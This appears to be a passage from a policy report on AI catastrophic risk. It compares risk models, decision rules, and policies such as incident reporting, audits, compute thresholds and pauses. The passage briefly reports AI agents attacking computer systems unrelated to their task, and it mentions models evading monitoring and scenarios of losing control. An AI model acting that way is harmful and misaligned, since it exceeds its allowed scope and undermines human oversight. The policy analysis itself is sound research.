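Their scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. Within each class, they looked for scenarios that covered all eight combinations of three either-or features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They wanted to avoid the bias in an American list of 15 disaster planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

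The team rated whether each capability applied in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects. They then used five decision rules to rank the capabilities from these ratings. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, while a stricter one counts only those in which it would stop the crisis.

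Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. But under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system came first with 32%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules still agree in a larger study, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk.

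The agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Four of the five rules set the same minimum for effectiveness, and only the fifth, which raises it, changes the ranking. None of the five measures worst loss or worst regret. The pilot also covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of the 12 could make the response fail. This result resembles Soares's view that survival requires many things to go right, and it deserves a larger test. But the ratings don't show how much any capability would reduce the probability of catastrophe, so a planner can't use them to calculate whether a capability is worth its cost.

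### Models of slower AI development

The closest thing to a stress test is the economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). In the model, a regulator wants to promise limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan therefore requires the promises to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

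The numbers come largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. A rival could catch up in about a year, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total.

Without protection, the final model's monthly risk is about 57 times the limit. To meet the limit, safety research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. This takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan fitted to the example, even with all computing power devoted to safety. That is 57% of 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as in the example.

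Gan also finds a policy that comes close to this limit, in which the developer first devotes all its computing power to safety and then follows the original development path. Computing power quadruples each year in the example, so a developer that starts that path a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for it, instead of half. The policy works if productivity is at least about 21% above the theoretical minimum, which is roughly 69% of the fitted value. At that level, the policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

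As with Boston's reservoirs, the regulator needs to judge only whether the unknown is above a threshold. But the 75% is a judgement, and the model has one main unknown, considers only misalignment and leaves out the rival's decisions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how much such a starting figure matters. In its main scenario, a government limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same proportional cut in accumulated risk reduces a starting probability of 25% to 10%. Applying that cut to Carlsmith's 5.1%, as an illustration, gives 1.9%. The benefit shrinks from 35 percentage points to about three, which could reverse the decision if the policy is expensive. The fall from 75% to 40% is itself an assumption from the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't evidence that the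 limit would work that well.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares pauses in AI development under two assumptions about how long the dangerous period lasts at full speed.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe if the period lasts 18 months | If it lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses alone and does safety research | 29% | 49% |
| Both sides pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
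| Both sides pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

With the longer period, the ranking stays the same, although the risk after a joint pause is about four times as high. These figures assume that both sides comply. A full stress test would vary compliance, the length of the period and the productivity of safety research together.

### Representing disagreement about the model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 workshop report, describes disagreement among its experts about the right structure for a risk model. Some methods represent a disaster as a tree of events, and others as a network of causes. Two groups that use different methods for the same danger may find their results hard to compare. Researchers also tend to describe their disagreements in the text instead of including them in the calculations.

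Adding inputs to a model increases the number of possible relationships between them that it has to account for. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, even though a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too.

The workshop participants therefore expected the field to need several models. If models with different assumptions disagree, comparing them can show which assumptions matter. The models may also give very different totals but rank policies in the same order, which could be enough for a decision. Agreement on the ranking is a good standard for AI policy, provided that the models don't share the same mistake. The two columns in the table above agree on the ranking, but they could share a mistake because they come from the same model.

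The report also suggests averaging models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each weather model by how well it has predicted past weather, but models of AI catastrophe have no comparable record, so someone would have to set the weights by judgement.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to show how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. A die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls belief, is then 1/6. The plausibility of a star, which is 1 minus the evidence against it, is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

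An expert who gives a 25% probability of AI catastrophe might mean 25% belief and 25% plausibility, or 0.1% belief and 99.7% plausibility. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. This would make surveys more informative, but policymakers would still need a way to choose a policy. If a precaution is worthwhile above a 2% risk, a range of 0.1% to 99.7% doesn't determine whether to take it.

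### The case against using probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three are missing for AI catastrophe.

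Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides much evidence about whether humans will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact because they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts and calculate the energy released. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which no comparably reliable theory exists.

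A good record in other subjects doesn't solve the problem either. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that calibration describes a forecaster's predictions as a group, not any single estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who does too but never reports less than 1%. If the lowest reported probability is f, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly

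1 ÷ f<sup>4</sup> with logarithmic scoring

1 ÷ f<sup>6</sup> with Brier scoring, which uses squared errors

For f = 1%, that means about 100 million or a trillion forecasts. If the second forecaster never went below 5%, logarithmic scoring would still need about 160,000 forecasts.

The argument about track records is convincing for very small risks, but it gives less reason to prefer one group's estimates to another's. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more than AI experts, although the later results of the 2022 tournament don't support that preference.

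They also argue that it isn't legitimate for the state in a liberal democracy to restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also thinks people can estimate the parts of an AI catastrophe separately, using past progress as evidence about future capabilities, existing misaligned systems as evidence about alignment, and extinctions caused by humans and invasive species as evidence about disempowerment. Such evidence makes the premises less arbitrary than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest,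 but it doesn't show whether the probability of disempowerment should be 5% or 40%.

Tokson prefers to rank policies by their worst possible loss, which he thinks favours regulation. This ranking favours regulation only if regulation would improve the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase existential risk, so they disagree with Tokson about the effect of regulation as well as the level of risk.

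### Whether a decision can avoid probabilities

The strongest reply is that rejecting a policy also involves a judgement about risk. The policy in the earlier example costs 1% of the loss and breaks even at a 2% risk. If only expected costs and benefits matter, rejecting it makes sense only when the risk is below 2%. An official who says the risk is unknowable and does nothing makes the same choice as one who is confident that it is below 2%.

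One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a similar point, that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk has no direct precedent, tested theory or forecasting record behind it either. The reader asked why policies should be required to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Requiring them to help if the risk is negligible excludes any policy that has a drawback, however small, and whose only benefit is preventing catastrophe.

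Even so, we can't infer a specific probability from the official's rejection of a policy. The official might put the risk at 10% but expect the policy to remove only a twentieth of it, which makes the break-even probability 20%. Someone with imprecise credences might consider it permissible either to accept or to reject the policy, and decide on other grounds.

The argument about legitimacy can also justify a higher threshold. If the loss of freedom counts as much as all the policy's other downsides, the break-even probability in the first example rises from 2% to 4%. But an absolute ban on acting without agreed evidence would forbid the policy even if the risk were 50%. The ban's defenders would need to explain why exposing people to that risk without their agreement is more legitimate than restricting AI developers.

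Another reader raised the harder problem that the break-even formula needs the risk without the policy, whereas people's estimates often include the precautions they expect. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that a government will adopt a policy that removes 80% of the risk, and therefore puts the total risk at 1%. The risk without the policy is then about 3.6%, since 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.6% + 0.1 × 3.6% is about 1%. If the policy costs 1% of the loss, it breaks even at a risk of 1.25%, so an official who used the 1% estimate would mistakenly reject it.

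Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a published estimate can't justify a costly policy by itself. But their argument doesn't justify inaction or remove the need to judge whether the risk exceeds a threshold. That judgement may be easier to debate in public than an exact probability. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that comparing several models can help repair conversations between experts, officials and the public.

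### What a full study would need

Existing work supplies some of the pieces of a full RDM study.

| Requirement | Closest work on AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model of how policies change the risk | Gan | Rivals' decisions, misuse and gradual disempowerment |
| Policies tested under varied assumptions | *Agreements Have a Clock* | Many assumptions varied together |
| Several model structures | *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* | A working set of models that test the same policies |
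| Plans that change course | Mengesha | Specific triggers and simulated responses |
| More than one ranking rule | Mengesha and colleagues | Rules based on loss and regret |

The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) designs a policy for each model structure by averaging over uncertain parameter values. It then compares the policies across 100 combinations of structures and parameter values and selects the one with the smallest worst-case regret. An AI study could do the same with Carlsmith's six steps, a model of a race between alignment and catastrophe, and a model in which survival requires several safeguards. It would have to specify what a policy changes in each model. For example, funding alignment research might raise the chance that one safeguard works in the safeguards model, but bring forward the date of a solution in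 the race model.

The study would also need a definition of failure that people with different values could adjust. It should count delayed benefits from AI and the chance that a policy concentrates power as downsides.

Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Testing every combination of three values for each of 12 inputs takes 531,441 runs. With five policies and four structures, the total is about 10.6 million runs, which an ordinary computer could manage if the models were as simple as the six-step argument. The simulation of interacting agents in the forum series would take much longer.

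According to the software proposal, there is no major technical hurdle to using these methods for AI, but that seems too optimistic. Nobody has good measurements of how much safety research reduces catastrophic risk or how rivals would respond to a pause. Researchers can test some of the links, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They would have to try a wide range of assumptions for the rest and record the evidence for each assumption, so they could rerun the study when that evidence changed.

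## Which AI policies hold up across the range of estimates

Governments and companies are adopting AI policies without waiting for such a study. The table compares five kinds of policy. Its last column shows roughly how high someone's estimate of the total risk must be for them to support each policy, provided they expect the policy to reduce that risk. A low estimate is below 1%, a middling one is from 1% to 10%, and a high one is above 10%.

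| Policy | Main premises it acts on | Do informed people dispute its direction? | Can a government reverse it? | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and transparency | High-impact failures | A little | Yes, but published information stays public | Low |
| Outside audits | Alignment difficulty | Yes, because of false assurance | Yes | Low |
| Cyber and biological defences | High-impact failures, disempowerment | A little | Mostly | Low or none |
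| Requirements triggered by compute or capability | Alignment difficulty | Yes, because developers may change how they train models | Yes | Low for reports, middling for long delays |
| A pause on frontier training | Alignment difficulty | Yes, strongly | Yes, but a lost lead may be permanent | Middling or high |

Someone who expects a policy to increase the risk of AI catastrophe has no reason to support it, whatever their estimate of that risk. This matters most for cheap policies. When a policy costs almost nothing, whether its expected benefit is positive or negative depends on whether it lowers or raises the risk, not on how large the risk is. A planner considering such a policy therefore gains much more from evidence about its effect than from a better estimate of the risk.

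### Incident reporting and transparency

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create reporting duties for the developers of the most advanced models. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties include timely reports of serious safety incidents and continuing risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers. Some companies already publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems themselves, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power.

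These duties act mainly on high-impact failures, because people can correct a dangerous fault only if they know about it. One recent case suggests that even a small incident can change minds. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons he decided that AI development should slow down. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so this is some evidence that companies can learn from each other's failures. It doesn't show that a government would respond as quickly to a stream of routine reports.

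There is little direct evidence on what reporting costs. Companies already investigate serious incidents, so writing up the results is probably cheap compared with training a model. But a duty to report that begins only after an incident may come too late. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight also needs records that companies make as events happen, as accountants do.

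Transparency could backfire mainly by helping competitors. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed details that it thought "could accelerate other AI developers". Confidential reports to a government would avoid most of this problem, though the public would learn less. Even a low estimate of catastrophic risk is enough to support a duty to report, because ordinary cyberattacks by AI systems are already a good reason for one.

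### Outside audits and the December deadline

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made to the White House. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

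The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The missing deadline is a serious gap because AI systems change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best system at the end of a six-month audit could handle tasks about three times as long as the best system at the start.

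Audits affect the alignment difficulty premise, which requires unsafe systems to look attractive enough to deploy. A good audit makes fewer of them look attractive. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), outsiders currently have no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices.

The available cost figures come from an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits twice a year. According to *The Auditor*, from thesythesis.ai, the draft set fines of $1 million a day for companies that didn't comply and provided $100 million a year for the audit programme, or $1 billion over ten years. As an illustration, if each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, the figure Jones took from American safety policy, a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Ten years of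 the programme would then cover its public cost if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by about 0.00003 percentage points.

To justify their cost, audits would have to reduce the risk by about 0.00003 percentage points. That is a tiny part of the superforecasters' 0.2% estimate, but more than Thorstad's entire estimate of 0.00002%. If the companies' own costs made the total a hundred times higher, audits would still have to remove only about 1.5% of a 0.2% risk. Cost is therefore a weak objection for almost everyone, and the case for audits depends on whether they work.

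Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, argues that people with very different views on existential risk can agree on audits, because companies shouldn't check their own safety work whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. But they could still disagree about how well audits would work. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that auditors whom developers choose and pay will tend to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for a favourable rating. A government could revoke lenient auditors' licences, but it would need the expertise to check their work, and a main reason for using private auditors is that governments lack that expertise.

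Independence is also hard to achieve because many assessors are small organisations that depend on money from the companies they assess (Tech Policy Press, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*). The people who know enough to examine a leading developer could usually work for one. Even an auditor with good access may be unable to show the public much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

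Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. This incentive fails for disasters large enough to bankrupt the insurer. Suppose an insurer has $50 billion in capital and a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing $16 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $16 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than its capital. Weil acknowledges this limit and recommends public oversight of extreme risks, but thinks many of the precautions insurers would demand against smaller harms would also make a catastrophe less likely.

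### Defences that work whatever the cause

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, to the first half of 2027. Better cryptography helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system that nobody controls.

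Defences like this reduce the risk of high-impact failures and, to a lesser extent, of disempowerment. They also reduce risks that Carlsmith's argument leaves out, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon. The case for them therefore depends less on the choice of premises than the case for the other policies.

Some defences would be worth buying even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A hypothetical $10 billion-a-year programme of disease monitoring and vaccine development would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a pandemic that costly by about 0.06 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.94%. A $100 billion-a-year programme would have to reduce that chance by about 0.6 points, which is more than half if it started at 1%. Spending that much would probably be justified only if AI added to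 the risk.

Better loss estimates would help set the right budget. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The exercise would improve estimates of the size of the losses more than estimates of their probability.

Few people think stronger defences would increase the risk, but some of the research behind them could help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for this reason. Defences may also fail against an AI system that gains power by persuading people or making itself useful to them. Governments can usually cancel a defence programme that doesn't work, but they can't withdraw dangerous research once it is public.

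### Compute and capability triggers

Many proposals impose extra requirements only on models that pass some threshold, often one based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model, and it exempts most small developers. The extra requirements usually address the premise about alignment difficulty.

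A common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models above the threshold would have missed them. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the disclosure refers to most models, not all, so the rule might still have covered Anthropic's largest ones.

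Anthropic now recommends a training compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on the higher threshold did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, in about 15 months developers will need only a tenth as much compute for the same result, and the lower threshold will miss systems as capable as those the higher one misses today.

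A lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that the rule would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. McCandlish thinks the rule could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Both could be right, since a rule can cover more of Anthropic's models and still cost a small company more in proportion to its income.

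Capability triggers measure something closer to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without help from an AI model. Developers can decide in advance how much improvement would require stronger safeguards. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no proper scale, so a one-point gain on a test can represent a large advance or a small one. This is a problem for rules that limit the speed of progress. It matters less for a rule based on whether novices can complete a specific dangerous task, because the result is either yes or no.

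Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. But later training can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

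Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for achieving results and can create its own alignment problems. A badly chosen trigger could therefore increase the risk. Anthropic proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors.

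Any trigger also has to leave time for the response, as with reservoirs. If task lengths double every 3.6 months and a safeguard takes about seven months to build, work has to start by the time systems can handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones. Regulators could rely less on any one measurement by applying the basic duties to developers above a certain size, as the FRONTIER Act would, and using model tests to decide when stricter duties begin.

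### The dispute over a pause

A pause would stop companies from training more capable models for a fixed period or until they met agreed conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for one in an open letter in 2023. Under Amodei's weaker proposal, companies would keep training models but slow down enough to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

The case for a pause starts with the fact that society can resume AI development after an unnecessary pause but can't recover from permanently losing control of AI. A pause would also give researchers time to learn. Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Today's models show many of the failures that researchers need to study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could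 greatly reduce the danger. At the current rate of progress, a one-year pause would postpone a roughly tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete.

A pause of a year or two would hardly affect whether APS systems exist by 2070, so almost all of its value depends on how people use the time. Joint pauses greatly reduced risk in the models described earlier, but those models assumed productive safety research and compliance by both sides.

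The case against a pause starts with the benefits that people would lose. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. There is no good estimate of how many people would die because of a year's delay, so the figures here are only illustrative. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths, or about 0.075% of humanity. If it would prevent half, the figure would be about 0.375%. The table shows how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to save as many lives as the delay would lose.

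| Risk without the pause | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | If AI would prevent half of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 38% of the risk | Not possible |
| 5.1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 44% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

To support the pause, someone with a low estimate would need to expect a large reduction in risk, while someone with a middling estimate would need to expect only a modest one. Bates's rough figure for the benefit of delay, 0.1 percentage points a year, is enough in the middle column but not in the last. These calculations count only people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for a pause, and including the wealth AI might create would weaken it. A lower estimate is enough to justify triggered requirements, because a safety test that delayed every model by a month would do a twelfth as much harm as a year's pause.

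The more serious objection is that less careful developers might not stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An invented example shows how this could reverse the effect of a pause. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of reaching dangerous AI first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless developer has the other 20%, with a 15% risk. The total risk is 7%.

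Suppose the careful developer pauses and uses the time to reduce its own risk to 3%. If the careless developer's chance of arriving first rises to 30%, the total risk falls to 6.6%, but if that chance rises to 40%, the total increases to 7.8%. The pause helps only if the chance stays below a third. Multiplying all the risks by the same number wouldn't move this threshold, so raising every estimate in this way can't justify a pause that pushes the chance above a third, and would make such a pause look worse.

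Supporters of a pause therefore need a way to make rivals comply. The low compute behind recent Claude models makes this harder, because an agreement that monitors only the largest computer clusters could miss important training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log all their computing work and let auditors check the records. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They accept that their basic method is too easy to cheat but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Even if that meant 6% of its entire computing power, a company that reported 20% could be using at most 26%. But the audits wouldn't reveal a developer that had stayed outside the agreement.

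A joint pause with reliable compliance checks is defensible at a middling estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A pause by one company or country needs strong evidence that its rivals are far behind or equally careful, whatever the estimate. Building the means to check compliance is much cheaper than pausing, so people with low estimates can reasonably support that first. Governments can end a pause by repealing the rule, but they may not be able to restore a lead that careful developers have lost.

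### What one agreed figure would leave unsettled

People who agreed that the total risk was 5% could still disagree about where it came from. Wallace and Anonymous 1, for example, reached similar totals for nearly opposite reasons. Someone who expects early correction, as Anonymous 1 did, should care a lot about protecting the reporting systems that make correction possible. Someone with Wallace's view would put more effort into keeping unsafe systems out of use.

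They could also disagree about which precautions were already factored into the 5%. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so he rejects the idea that its odds are fixed like those of a dice roll.

Other disagreements are about who should bear the burden and who should decide. A patient who needs a new treatment has more to lose from a delay than a healthy person of the same age. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. A slowdown could help preserve that lead. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

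### When cheap and flexible measures do harm

Reporting rules and audits may have no effect, though people often treat them as safe choices under uncertainty because they cost little and governments can change them later. A company could meet the White House deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has limited access and no date for finishing. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warns that when people don't agree on what an audit is, they may pass laws that only appear to achieve their goals.

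An audit can also make people less careful. Suppose 20 of every 100 new AI systems are dangerous, and ordinary precautions would prevent harm from half of those, leaving ten that cause harm. An audit then catches eight of the 20 and keeps them out of use. If developers stop taking precautions with every system that passes, the remaining 12 all cause harm, two more than without the audit. In this example, the audit has to catch more than half of the dangerous systems to reduce harm. A comment on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* raises a similar concern, that honest test results could make the public complacent about AI in general.

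Weak measures can displace stronger ones, sometimes deliberately. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act combined its audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In October, a leaked bill from Anthropic caused a similar dispute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked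 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company agreed to change it.

The size of this effect depends on politics as much as technology. Suppose an audit law would remove 4% of the risk and a stronger law would remove 20%. If passing the audit law lowers the chance of the stronger one from 30% to 5%, the country loses an expected reduction of 5% and gains one of 4%. The audit law is worth passing only if it lowers that chance by less than 20 percentage points. It could also raise the chance, by training inspectors and producing evidence that persuades legislators. A national standard may likewise be stronger than anything most states would have passed.

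Lawmakers can reduce these dangers by setting deadlines for audits, requiring auditors to disclose what they couldn't examine, and not giving companies legal immunity for passing. They can also let states set stricter rules. Being able to change a rule later is less useful if the change would come too late. If AI keeps improving at the current rate, the length of tasks it can complete will double ten times during a three-year freeze on state laws.
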